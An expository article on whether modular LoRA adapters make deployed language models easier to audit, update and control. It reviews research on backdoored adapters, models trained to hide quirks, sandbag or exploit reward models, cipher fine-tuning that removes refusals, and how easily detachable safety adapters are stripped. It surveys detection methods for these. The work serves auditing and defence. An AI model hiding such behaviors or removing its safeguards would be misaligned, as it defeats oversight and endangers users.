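# Whether modular adapters make deployed AI behavior easier to audit, update and control

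## What an adapter is and what is claimed for it

An adapter is a small set of trained weights that a developer adds to a large AI model, called the base model, to change how it behaves while the base model's own weights stay fixed. Most of the work on adapters concerns language models, which turn a prompt into text by passing it through many layers. Each layer multiplies its input by matrices of weights, which are numbers set during earlier training. An organization that deploys a language model often starts with one that someone else trained, then adjusts it to suit its own task, customers or safety policy.

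One way to customize a model is full fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training it on new examples and lets all the weights change. This produces a separate model as large as the original. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that one stored copy of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, took 350 gigabytes, so a hundred customized versions would fill about 35 terabytes.

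Adapters began as a way to save memory. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019) inserted small "bottleneck" layers into a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and trained little else. The term has since broadened, and *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library, uses it for a wide family of methods that are modular and train few weights. The claim in dispute is that modularity also makes a deployed model easier to audit, update and control, which goes well beyond the original aim of saving memory.

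### How a LoRA adapter works

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the commonest adapter. It leaves a weight matrix W₀ of the base model alone and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The developer chooses the rank r and keeps it small, and α is a constant that scales the update. For an input x, the layer outputs W₀x + (α/r)BAx, the base layer's output plus a correction. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is at first identical to the base model, and only A and B change during training.

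A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a width that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses as its example, holds 16,777,216 weights. A LoRA update of rank r needs r weights for every row and r for every column, so at rank 16 it has 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 weights, or 0.78% of the matrix. Over a whole model the share can be far smaller, because developers may adapt only some of the matrices. Hu and colleagues adapted two matrices in each layer at rank 4, which cut the file for one version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred such versions and the base model they share need about 354 gigabytes.

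The parameter count is a poor guide to how much an adapter can do, although an auditor can use it to estimate the file size, which is small when the adapter contains under 1% of the weights. Multiplying B by A gives a full 4096 by 4096 matrix, which can alter every one of the 16.8 million entries in W₀. The low rank restricts the variety of the change, because the correction to that layer's output is some mixture of the same 16 directions whatever the input. Later layers then process the corrected output, and a small correction can lead to a very different answer.

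### Separate, merged, composed and side modules

Whether an adapter can still be turned off depends on how the operator runs it. In the simplest arrangement, the server keeps A and B separate from the base weights and adds their correction during each computation. Skipping that correction turns the adapter off and restores the base model with its weights unchanged. The server can also use different adapters for requests that arrive together, although Hu and colleagues recommend this only where response time is not critical.

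The main reason to give up the separation is response time. Bottleneck adapters add delay because they have to run in sequence with the base model's own layers. Hu and colleagues found that on GPT-2 medium, a small older model, these adapters added between 21% and 30% to the time for a single short input. A LoRA adapter avoids this delay if the operator merges it, which means computing W once and storing it in place of W₀. After merging, the server can no longer skip the adapter. Someone who has the merged weights can recover W₀ only if they also have a copy of the base model to reload, or A and B, which let them subtract the update, apart from rounding error.

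Composition means running two or more adapters on the base model at once, so the weights become W₀ + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂, where each ΔW is a LoRA update. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge et al., 2024) reviews methods that mix LoRA "plugins" to handle new tasks. As long as the adapters stay separate, the operator can drop one and keep the others, though the remaining combination may be untested. Merging them all removes that option and, as *Adaptive Minds* (2025) points out, entangles their contributions. In that system, the base model instead picks a suitable adapter for each query, which keeps a visible record of which adapter was used.

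A side module reads the base model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, and uses them to classify the text or adjust the final output. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes safety modules of this kind built at Apple. A side module adds nothing to the base model's matrices and doesn't change its computation, so an operator can switch the module off by ignoring its output.

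### The case for keeping behavior in adapters

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) bring together the main claims for adapters in *Palette*. They suggest managing a model's safety training "as a modular layer rather than a monolithic training artifact". Each adapter would have a documented scope, which would help an auditor. Operators could remove or swap adapters without changing the base model, and update each one as policy changes. Different groups of authorized users could have different safety settings. The wording is appropriately cautious, because the experiments measure refusals and general ability, not whether audits or rollbacks become easier.

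A separate adapter can help an auditor decide what to test. With a fully fine-tuned model, the auditor has a complete new set of weights to examine. With an adapter, the auditor has a base model that others may already have tested, a file containing everything that changed, and a statement of what the change was for. The auditor can run the same prompts with and without the adapter, and any consistent difference must come from adding it. The auditor can then focus on the adapter's stated scope and the areas close to it.

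For updates and rollback (returning a live system to an earlier version), the most developed proposal is *MinT* (2026), a system that trains and serves many adapters on a few base models that stay loaded in memory. For each trained behavior, it records the base version, the rank, the adapted matrices, the latest training checkpoint and the exported revisions. Going back to an earlier revision means loading a small file onto a base model that is already running. *Macaron-V1* (2026) describes a similar registry, in which the base model, the adapters and the surrounding software each have their own release schedule. It acknowledges that fixed base weights do not guarantee fixed behavior, because the adapters, the surrounding software or the rules that assign requests to adapters can change. The base model also changes eventually, and Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, found that old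 adapters can fit an updated base badly.

The claim about customers is that a few adapters can replace many separately trained models. If a provider wants to allow or block ten sensitive subjects separately for each customer, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible profiles, too many to train a model for each. Ten adapters, one for each subject, could in principle cover them all by composition, but only if they behave the same way in combination as they do separately. Tan and colleagues, who make this argument, acknowledge that the provider must already have verified who the customer is, that gaps in the training examples can cause unsafe answers in related areas, and that adapters for closely related subjects may conflict.

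### The case against

An attacker who holds the files can remove any module that the operator can remove. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that with open-weight models, which anyone may download, external safeguards such as content filters "can be trivially disabled". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists deleting protective code as one way to remove such a model's safeguards. Neither passage is specifically about adapters, but the description fits a safety adapter (one meant to make the model refuse or soften harmful answers) very well when it ships as a separate file. An attacker can disable the adapter by not loading that file, which takes no training run or skill.

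How much it matters that a safety adapter can be removed depends on who has access to the weights. If a provider runs the model on its own servers, users can't access the base model or the adapter. If the weights are public, full fine-tuning doesn't prevent removal either, since malicious actors can undo earlier safety training, according to the same international report. The objection is therefore about how much effort removal takes, which is almost none for a detachable adapter and at least some further training for safety behavior spread through all the weights.

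Interaction between modules is a harder problem because it can arise without an attacker and on a provider's own servers. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) showed that adapters that each pass safety tests alone can be unsafe together, and that a large collection has too many combinations to check. The combined effect of adapters on behavior is not simply the sum of their separate effects, even though their weight updates add, because each layer transforms the previous layer's output. A single adapter can also interact badly with the base model. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) starts from the case of an adapter that specializes a model in some domain but also stops it from refusing requests.

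*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) states the objection in general form. Suppose a forbidden outcome requires two abilities, and each of two components has only one of them. Neither component can reach the outcome alone, so both pass inspection, but together they can reach it. The paper uses a proof along these lines to conclude that checking components one by one gives no formal guarantee about the whole system, however carefully each is designed. The proof concerns agents with listed capabilities, so it applies to adapters only by analogy, and it doesn't estimate how often such failures occur. It does rule out inferring that a system is safe because every adapter passed inspection.

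The remaining objection is that nobody can trace a bad output cleanly to one module. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) accept that modularity would help to trace failures and assign liability if AI components kept their own properties when joined, but they argue that the components usually mix like "a blended soup". In their formal version, different sets of upstream steps can produce a final model with the same behavior, so nobody can work back from the behavior to a single set of causes. Their example is a fine-tuned model, and a supporter of adapters can fairly reply that an operator who keeps adapters separate at least has a list of the components.

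Knowing which components a system contains does not show which of them caused a particular answer. An auditor can switch one off and run the prompt again, but *The Hydra Effect* (2023) gives a reason to distrust the result. It reports that when one attention layer (which relates the words of a text to one another) was disabled during factual recall, another increased its effect and compensated. A component may therefore have produced an answer even if the answer stays the same without it. The experiment tested layers inside a language model, not adapters, so it is more a warning about the method than a finding about adapters. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues that blending components makes it harder to audit the full range of behaviors their interactions produce.

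### What the alternatives already provide

Whether adapters are a good way to provide rollbacks, or a separate policy for each customer, depends on whether the operator could get the same benefit without them. There are three main alternatives. A stored full checkpoint is a complete saved copy of a fully fine-tuned model, which the operator can reload at any time. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before the user's conversation. A guardrail model is a separate classifier that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks those that break a policy.

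Full checkpoints offer more of the same advantages as adapters than advocates of modularity tend to admit. An operator who has both the base model and the fine-tuned one can subtract the first set of weights from the second to get an exact record of the change. They can also run both models on the same prompts, or reload last month's version. The adapter's advantage on these points is mostly its size, 35 megabytes versus 350 gigabytes for a full checkpoint in the GPT-3 example. That difference is decisive for a provider with hundreds of customers but matters little to a company that runs one product and releases a new version twice a year.

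System prompts have an advantage over weights because people can read them. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), which concerns AI agents in credit processing, bars weight updates and permits changes only to instructions, tool-calling logic and the way components fit together, because a bank supervisor expects every change to have a cause, a test, an approver and a way to reverse it. An edit to a text can meet that expectation line by line, whereas a weight update does not break down into named changes. This argument slightly overstates the difference, since an adapter file can also have a version number, an approver and a predecessor, as the records in *MinT* show, though it lacks a readable list of differences. All 540 of the credit system's experimental logs passed their integrity checks, but identical instructions can still produce different behavior if the provider changes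 the underlying model. The system's permitted edits also cannot enable tasks that the base model cannot do, and further training, with or without an adapter, has a clear advantage for those tasks.

Guardrail models are the closest alternative to adapters for updating behavior and applying customer policies. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a service that, without an adapter, sends each customer's requests to a chosen guardrail version, tests new versions in the background, introduces them gradually and can reverse a release instantly. Krishna and colleagues want to replace separate guardrails and object to the computation and delay they add, but grant that developers can already build and update them independently of the main model.

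System prompts, like adapters, can make the source of a bad output hard to find. According to *Position is Power* (2025), several organizations in a supply chain may each add a system prompt to the same model, and each can see only its own. If the model begins to show bias against a group, none of them can tell whether the cause is its own prompt, an earlier one or the interaction between them. This problem therefore counts against adapters only where they make the source harder to find than a stack of prompts would.

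## Auditing a single adapter

An auditor who receives an adapter needs to find out whether it does what its developer claims and whether it does anything else. The checks that need the least compute examine the adapter's weights without running a model. Others run the base model with and without the adapter and look for differences, or train another adapter that makes the modified model describe its own behavior. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on models they had deliberately trained to have a hidden behavior, because they can only score an audit if they know the right answer. They know much less about how well the methods work on adapters that others made for an ordinary purpose.

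### Checking the weights alone

Weight-only checks would be most useful to a public repository such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload an adapter. A repository may hold thousands of adapters, too many to test each one at length. Testing is also a poor way to find a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, because the tester doesn't know the trigger.

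Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, look for backdoors in the shape of the LoRA update. A backdoor often links one trigger to one response, and they expected such a simple lesson to produce an unusually concentrated update. An update ΔW of rank r is a sum of r simple patterns, and its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ give the strength of each pattern. The detector computes five statistics:

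- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the overall size of the update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries
- the share of the largest singular value in the total, E = σ₁ / Σσⱼ
- the entropy H = −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ, where πⱼ is each singular value's share of the total, which is low when a few patterns dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high when most entries are close to zero and a few are very large

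It does this for each of the four weight matrices in one attention layer, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. A logistic regression (a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs) turns them into a score, and the detector flags any adapter whose score passes a threshold.

The experiment used three small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. For each one, the researchers trained 400 harmless adapters and 100 with backdoors to calibrate the detector, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. The detector classified every test adapter correctly on all three models.

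The test adapters closely resembled the calibration adapters. Both sets used the same two triggers, the rare string "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", and in both, 1% to 5% of the training examples were poisoned. The harmless test adapters came from four datasets that the calibration set also covered. The experiment therefore shows that the detector recognizes new examples of the attacks it was calibrated on, but leaves open whether it would catch a different kind of backdoor.

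The adapters were also simpler than many real ones. The main experiments placed the update in layer 21 alone, whereas developers often adapt every layer. A combined measure of how easily the two groups could be told apart, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.79 for updates at layer 21 but 0.07 at layer 9. The most informative statistic was kurtosis for Llama, entropy for Gemma and the share of the largest singular value for Qwen, so a repository would need a new set of labeled adapters for every model family it wanted to screen. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker isn't trying to evade the detector. They acknowledge that an attacker who was could spread the malicious update more evenly across patterns or matrices.

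Even without such an attacker, zero false alarms among 50 harmless adapters is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. At that rate, a scan of a repository with 10,000 adapters, ten of them poisoned, would flag about 600 harmless adapters along with the ten poisoned ones.

A more ambitious aim is to infer an adapter's training objective from its weights. For *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B. Ten were healthy adapters that learned to imitate good answers. Fourteen came from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make one more likely than the other. Paul reversed the pairs, so eight of these adapters learned to prefer harmful answers and six learned to prefer unhelpful ones. Paul built most of the rest by steering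 rather than ordinary training. Here, steering meant calculating a direction in the model's activations linked to a behavior and writing it directly into the LoRA matrices.

The measure of success was AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen adapter of one kind above a randomly chosen adapter of another. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Paul's classifier, which used statistics like those above plus the direction of each update, reached 1.00 in every comparison between healthy, harmful and unhelpful adapters. The comparisons with healthy adapters are hard to interpret, because the healthy adapters were also trained by a different method. The comparison between adapters trained on harmful and unhelpful preferences is easier to interpret, since only the training data differed, but its test set contained just five adapters.

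After training on DPO adapters, the classifier failed completely on steered adapters, which are made by a different method. It rated every steered adapter as healthier than every DPO adapter, an AUC of 0.00. This looks like a serious weakness, although the steered adapters were a poor test because they made the model produce incoherent text. The safest reading is that an auditor shouldn't trust such a classifier on adapters made by a method outside its calibration set.

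Paul also compared the classifier's scores with each model's attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests it answers instead of refusing. Across 24 adapters, the rank correlation was 0.72, mostly because of the gap between the healthy group and the rest. The adapters with reversed helpfulness also received high scores, but their attack success rate averaged 15.3%, close to the 11.2% of the healthy adapters and well below the 26.6% of those trained to prefer harmful answers. An auditor could tell from a high score that an adapter's training had been unusual, but would still have to run the model to find out whether it had become dangerous.

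### Comparing activations with and without the adapter

Model diffing means comparing a model before and after training to find out what the training changed. The simplest way to do this for an adapter is to run the same prompts with and without it, which works well if the auditor knows what to ask. Otherwise, the auditor can compare the models' internal activations, which may show a change even on text unrelated to that change.

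Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their method the Activation Difference Lens. It works as follows:

1. Take 10,000 samples of ordinary text, chosen without any knowledge of the fine-tuning data.
2. Run the base model and the fine-tuned model on each sample, and record the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens (words or pieces of words).
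3. At each position j, subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, and average the result over all the samples: δ̄ⱼ = mean(hⱼ,fine-tuned − hⱼ,base).
4. Translate the five average differences into words.

Averaging over samples that have little in common tends to cancel out differences that depend on a particular text, which leaves any shift that the fine-tuned model makes regardless of the text.

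The translation uses two main techniques. The first is to insert the average difference into a short artificial prompt and see which tokens the model predicts. The second, steering, is to add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it answers an unrelated request, which exaggerates whatever the training added. When the researchers steered a model trained to express a love of cats and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the reply drifted to cats and coffee. Under steering, a model trained on risky financial advice answered the same request by talking about high-growth stocks.

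The 33 test models covered four kinds of training. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on bad advice that made them behave badly in other areas too, six had learned to give hints about a secret word, and one had picked up a preference for cats from lists of numbers. They ranged from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. For each test model, an AI agent received the translated differences, could send five prompts to both versions, and then described what the fine-tuning was for. Another model graded the description from 1 to 5.

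The agent earned at least a 2 on 91% of the models. The best agent that could only send prompts did so on 39%, even with 50 prompts. An agent that had the activation differences but sent no prompts still reached 82%. However, a grade of 2 usually required identifying only the general subject of the training, such as baking or medicine. A grade of at least 4 required much more specific detail, and the agent reached it on 30% of the models, compared with 1% for prompting alone. An auditor using this method could therefore often tell where to look, but would usually need further testing to establish the actual behavior.

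The method worked so well partly because the training was narrow. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can reduce its errors by favoring baking in every context. To test this explanation, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference with the corresponding part from the base model. Predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested, but improved on ordinary text in two of them, as expected if this constant bias was overfitting.

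Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the signal. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened it considerably, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The mixture also made the false facts harder to learn in one small Llama model, but this effect was much smaller in the other two models. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant left few or no readable traces.

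The sensitivity to mixing is a problem for auditors because developers have innocent reasons to add ordinary data, such as preserving a model's general abilities. An attacker could add it to weaken the traces and give the same explanation. Adapters for a single specialized job probably fall between the narrow test models and a chat assistant. In a limited check on models adapted to particular domains, Minder and colleagues found traces that were weaker but still partly detectable.

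### Counting the tokens that became more likely

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, address the problem of mixed training data by comparing what the two models predict. Before a language model chooses its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. For each token v after a piece of text x, Diff Mining calculates how much the fine-tuning raised that score:

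Δᵥ(x) = ℓᵥ,fine-tuned(x) − ℓᵥ,base(x)

It then finds the K tokens with the largest increases at every position and counts how often each token makes the list:

s(v) = Σₙ Σₜ 1[v is among the K largest increases at position t of text n]

The tokens with the highest counts give the auditor a rough picture of the training. Kocher and colleagues suggest using K = 100 and the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 texts, so a token can appear on at most 30,000 lists. The method needs only the two models' logits and a shared vocabulary, not their activations or weights.

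The count can include changes that would never appear in the models' answers. Suppose fine-tuning raises the logit for "cake" in a sentence about football, but "cake" is still a very unlikely next word. Neither model will write it, yet a small increase repeated across thousands of positions will move "cake" up the list. The Activation Difference Lens, by contrast, relies on a strong and constant shift, which ordinary training data dilutes.

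Kocher and colleagues tested both methods on mixtures ranging from pure fine-tuning data to two parts ordinary text per part of fine-tuning data. At every ratio, Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens, and an auditing agent given its list scored higher. This is direct evidence that mixing in ordinary data hides the change from one method without removing it from the model. However, the comparison covered only a small family of test models and used the same kind of AI graders as the earlier work.

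A harder test used an open copy of a model that Anthropic researchers had built for an auditing game. The model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, had learned 52 false claims about reward models, the models that score answers during training, and had then been trained not to reveal them. One claim was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. Diff Mining produced tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". Several of its top tokens were versions of "AI".

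These results depend on the text the auditor chooses. One claim was that reward models favor Spanish answers that mention a color, and color words appeared with Spanish or multilingual text. Another claim, about writing probabilities as odds, appeared with a set of school mathematics problems. Auditors should therefore include text in the languages and subjects that matter for the planned use.

Matching tokens to claims is also much easier with the list of 52 claims. An auditor who finds only "Kotlin" near the top can reasonably test some Kotlin code, but can't tell from the token that the model avoids a particular feature of the language, or why. A harmless adapter for Kotlin programmers would probably put the same token near the top.

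### Training a model to report what it has learned

Introspection adapters are meant to fill that gap. They are trained to make fine-tuned versions of one base model describe in plain language what they have learned. The auditor loads an introspection adapter on top of the adapter under investigation and asks the combined model about its unusual behavior.

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of the idea that shows both its promise and its main difficulties. The researchers trained thousands of small adapters, each of which made a model bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, when the prompt contained a secret code. They then trained one more, the introspection adapter, to make these models name their topic. On 100 new topic adapters for Qwen3-4B, the models' reports scored 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy,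 against 1.21 when the researchers asked the same question without the introspection adapter. The result is impressive because the reports did not depend on knowing the code.

However, the skill did not transfer to a different kind of training. The same introspection adapter scored only 1.25 on models that had learned a news story. A version trained to report the secret codes themselves got none of 100 right on any of the five models tested, about the same as random guessing. An auditor in this position might know that an adapter contains a hidden topic and have good grounds to reject it, but would not have an input that triggers the behavior.

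Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, improved the transfer with a much larger base model, more varied training and an additional training stage. Their main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train many adapters Δᵢ for the base model M, each with a known behavior. The full collection had 682, in eight categories that included backdoors, harmless quirks, harmful role-play and sandbagging (deliberately performing worse than the model can).
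2. Write questions about each model's behavior, with a correct first-person answer for each.
3. Load each Δᵢ with its weights fixed, add the introspection adapter A, and adjust only A to make the correct answers more likely. In symbols, training minimizes −log p(y | x) for the combined model M + Δᵢ + A, averaged over the models, questions x and correct answers y.
4. Use DPO to favor accurate reports over invented ones. Another model scores sample reports from 1 to 10, and training favors reports that score at least 7 over reports that score at least two points lower. Further pairs contrast the true description with descriptions of unrelated behaviors.

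The same A has to work for every Δᵢ, so it can't store the answer for a single model. The researchers also removed some superficial clues from the training data, because A might otherwise have learned only to recognize those. They suspect that A mostly brings out information that the fine-tuned model can already access. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 version in a single layer still achieved 69% of the performance of the full rank-16 version. The researchers don't claim that this amounts to introspection in a strict sense.

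The main test was AuditBench, a benchmark of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, such as covert loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. The models had been trained to deny these behaviors. An AI agent investigated each model using one auditing tool and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right. With introspection adapters, the agent succeeded 59% of the time. It succeeded 53% of the time with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that relied on access to the model's internals.

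Training an introspection adapter takes extra effort, and on this benchmark it raised the success rate only six percentage points above the 53% achieved with a tool that works through prompts and responses alone. An auditor might also have to investigate up to nine wrong guesses to find the correct one. Because all 56 models had a hidden behavior, the success rate doesn't show how often the agent would clear a harmless model.

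False alarms are a serious problem. Shenoy and colleagues found that introspection adapters often report behaviors from their own training set that the model under investigation doesn't have. They measured this for sandbagging, using two models from a UK AI Security Institute auditing game in which ten other detection methods had failed. The introspection adapter produced reports of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses from these models and in 15.8% of responses from comparable models that were not sandbagging.

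A report of sandbagging was therefore about twice as likely if the model was sandbagging. This is useful evidence when an auditor already has grounds for suspicion, but weak evidence otherwise. If one adapter in 100 were sandbagging, and these rates applied to all of them, a single report of sandbagging would be right only about 2% of the time. Taking many responses from each model would help separate sandbagging models from the rest, but the test included only two sandbagging models, so nobody knows how much the rates vary from model to model.

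Shenoy and colleagues also tested the introspection adapter on the model that had learned to exploit preferences falsely attributed to reward models in 52 claims. With the adapter, its answers to 100 general questions revealed 16 of the 52 behaviors, compared with 2 without it. The answers never stated the model's central aim, to obtain high scores from reward models. Diff Mining, applied to an open copy of the same model, found tokens related to a similar share of the claims. The introspection adapter gave full descriptions rather than the single words Diff Mining produced, but neither method found most of the behaviors.

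The most practical result may concern companies that let customers fine-tune a model through an online service. A customer can use training data that looks harmless or unreadable to teach a model to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. Shenoy and colleagues built nine such models. Summaries of the introspection adapter's reports, each limited to five guesses, identified the loss of refusals in 57.8% of attempts and at least once for seven of the nine models. The reports never mentioned the cipher, so they described the effect of the attack but not how to reproduce it.

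### Unintended changes in public adapters

All the adapters in these experiments carried a deliberately implanted behavior. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer-support conversations usually worries instead that the training has accidentally weakened the model's refusals. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez et al., 2026) tests whether introspection adapters can report such side effects. Its evidence is especially relevant because it comes from 213 public adapters downloaded from Hugging Face, rather than adapters made for the study.

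The researchers first measured how each adapter changed the harmfulness of the model's answers. They ran 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks, fraud and copyright infringement, through the base model with and without the adapter. An AI judge scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The shift in each category was the average score with the adapter minus the average without it. The researchers then trained introspection adapters to report whether the model had become safer, riskier or neither, and kept back some adapters and categories for testing.

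They also designed a new version, the Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter (DAIA). The standard version works on the input to each layer, and its output is added to the contributions of the base model and the adapter under investigation. DAIA receives these two contributions as separate inputs, so it can learn to examine the adapter's effect directly. As simpler comparisons, the researchers used a probe, which is an ordinary classifier that takes the model's activations as input, and a rule that always gives the most common answer from the training set. The table shows how often each method correctly reported the direction of change for adapters it had not seen in training.

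| Method | Qwen3-14B, familiar categories | Gemma3-12B, familiar categories | Qwen3-14B, new categories | Gemma3-12B, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 64.6% | 53.7% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Probe | 66.4% | 50.9% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Standard introspection adapter | 71.6% | 52.7% | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| DAIA | 72.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

DAIA had the highest accuracy in every column, but it beat always giving the same answer by at most about eight percentage points, and by less than one on new categories with Gemma. Methods that often give the common answer score well on accuracy, and DAIA did not consistently beat the standard version on measures that give each answer equal weight. The probe did better than DAIA overall when the adapters were familiar and only the categories were new. Yoshida and colleagues accept that the classification results alone do not establish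 a clear practical advantage for introspection, but point out that introspection, unlike a probe, can also produce a written explanation. Both kinds of introspection adapter did considerably better at explanation than asking the fine-tuned model directly.

These weak results reflect a harder task as well as the use of public adapters. A small accidental shift in refusals is harder to describe than a deliberate habit of recommending chocolate. But most companies face this harder task, and for now the older approach looks better. An auditor can run the 1,523 requests with and without the adapter and measure the shift directly, which is how the researchers obtained the correct answers. Once the introspection adapter exists, an introspection report takes less work than these tests, so it could help auditors decide which of several hundred adapters to test first.

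### What changes when the model is fully fine-tuned

Most of these methods would work just as well without an adapter. The Activation Difference Lens needs activations from two models, and Diff Mining needs only their logits. Neither requires the difference between the models to be low-rank or stored in a separate file, so an auditor can also use them to compare a fully fine-tuned model with its base model.

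Introspection adapters can also work on full fine-tunes, though this is less certain. Goel and colleagues trained theirs only on rank-1 updates, then tested it on models whose weights had all changed. The adapter still performed strongly on Gemma3-4B. On Qwen3-4B, its performance dropped but remained well above the simple baselines. Weight-only checks are the least certain to work on full fine-tunes. An auditor could calculate singular values for the difference between a full fine-tune and its base, but Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested only LoRA adapters, and Paul says it is unknown whether his findings hold for full fine-tuning.

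These comparisons require the right base model. If a supplier provides a fully fine-tuned model, or one with an adapter merged into it, and withholds the original, the auditor has nothing to subtract and has to examine the model as a whole. A separate adapter can't run without a base model, so anyone who can use it can also make the comparison, provided that the base is the version the adapter was trained on.

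Because the adapter is a separate file, the auditor also doesn't have to load a complete second model for every comparison. DAIA uses the same separation, since the adapter's contribution to each layer is already available separately. With a full fine-tune, the auditor could calculate an equivalent contribution from the difference between the two sets of weights, but would have to store and process matrices as large as the model's own.

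System prompts and guardrail models require different audits. A system prompt is already readable, so the auditor mainly has to test whether the model follows it. For a guardrail model, the auditor can measure how often it wrongly blocks or allows labeled examples. Its errors may be hard to explain, but the auditor has less need to search for an unknown behavior because the guardrail only outputs a decision about a text.

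### Behavior inherited from the base model

Comparing two models is poorly suited to finding behavior that they share. If the base model gives biased medical advice and the adapter leaves that advice unchanged, subtracting one version's logits from the other's will not reveal the bias, because the logits are the same wherever the adapter has no effect. An auditor could then correctly conclude that the adapter had not introduced a bias, even though the deployed system still had one.

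Introspection adapters can sometimes report inherited behavior because they do not subtract one model from the other. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench behaviors: giving Anthropic researchers unusually positive feedback, and passing programming tests by writing the expected answers into the code. When a model acquired one of these behaviors after the introspection adapter had been trained, 22% of reports described it for one behavior and 26% for the other. When the base model had the behavior throughout that training, the figures fell to 8% and 10%.

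Both lower rates still exceed the 0% that the researchers obtained by questioning the models directly. But they are too low to rely on, and false alarms make the reports harder to use. Shenoy and colleagues found that invented reports were especially common when they applied an introspection adapter to its own base model. The experiment also omitted the DPO stage, which might have improved the results.

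An audit of an adapter therefore has to come with a separate audit of the base model, using methods that examine the whole model instead of the difference between two models. Keeping many adapters on one base can save work here, because an operator with 200 adapters can audit the base thoroughly once and then run a comparison for each adapter. The same plan works for 200 full fine-tunes of that base, though they take more storage. In both cases, each comparison covers only one adapter or fine-tune, so the operator still has to test any combinations it intends to run. It also has to repeat the audits when the base model changes.

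## Testing an adapter with the base model and with other adapters

An adapter does nothing without a base model, so each test result applies only to the combination tested. Loading a second adapter can change the result even if the first adapter's file is unchanged.

### Why weight updates add but behavior does not

Suppose a model computes a score for each harmful request and refuses whenever the score is above zero. For one request, the base model's score is 3. A medical adapter and a legal adapter each lower it by 2. With either adapter alone, the score is 1, so the model refuses. With both, the score is −1, so the model answers.

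A tester who recorded only whether the model refused would conclude that neither adapter had any effect. Sampling many answers to the same request and counting the refusals would often show them becoming less frequent before they disappeared.

Even this would miss some interactions, because the example assumes that the two effects on the score add. In a network with several layers they usually don't. Take two consecutive layers with weight matrices W and V, and ignore any operations between them. For an input x, their output is VWx. If one adapter adds ΔW to the first layer and another adds ΔV to the second, the output becomes:

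(V + ΔV)(W + ΔW)x = VWx + VΔWx + ΔVWx + ΔVΔWx

The terms VΔWx and ΔVWx are the adapters' separate effects. The term ΔVΔWx appears only when both adapters are present, so testing either one alone cannot measure it. This term is small if both updates are small, but a language model has dozens of layers with nonlinear operations between them, and developers often adapt many of those layers at once.

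### What a single adapter does to refusals

*You Snooze, You Lose* gives the broadest measurements of how adapters for specialized fields affect safety. It covers eight fields, including medicine, law and chemistry, and seven base models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. The average attack success rate was 69.8% for adapters trained only on material from their field and 1.4% for adapters whose training data also included safety examples.

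All seven models were pre-trained checkpoints, which had learned to predict text but had not had the later training that teaches a chat assistant to refuse. The experiment therefore shows that training in a specialized field doesn't create refusals, not that the adapters removed them.

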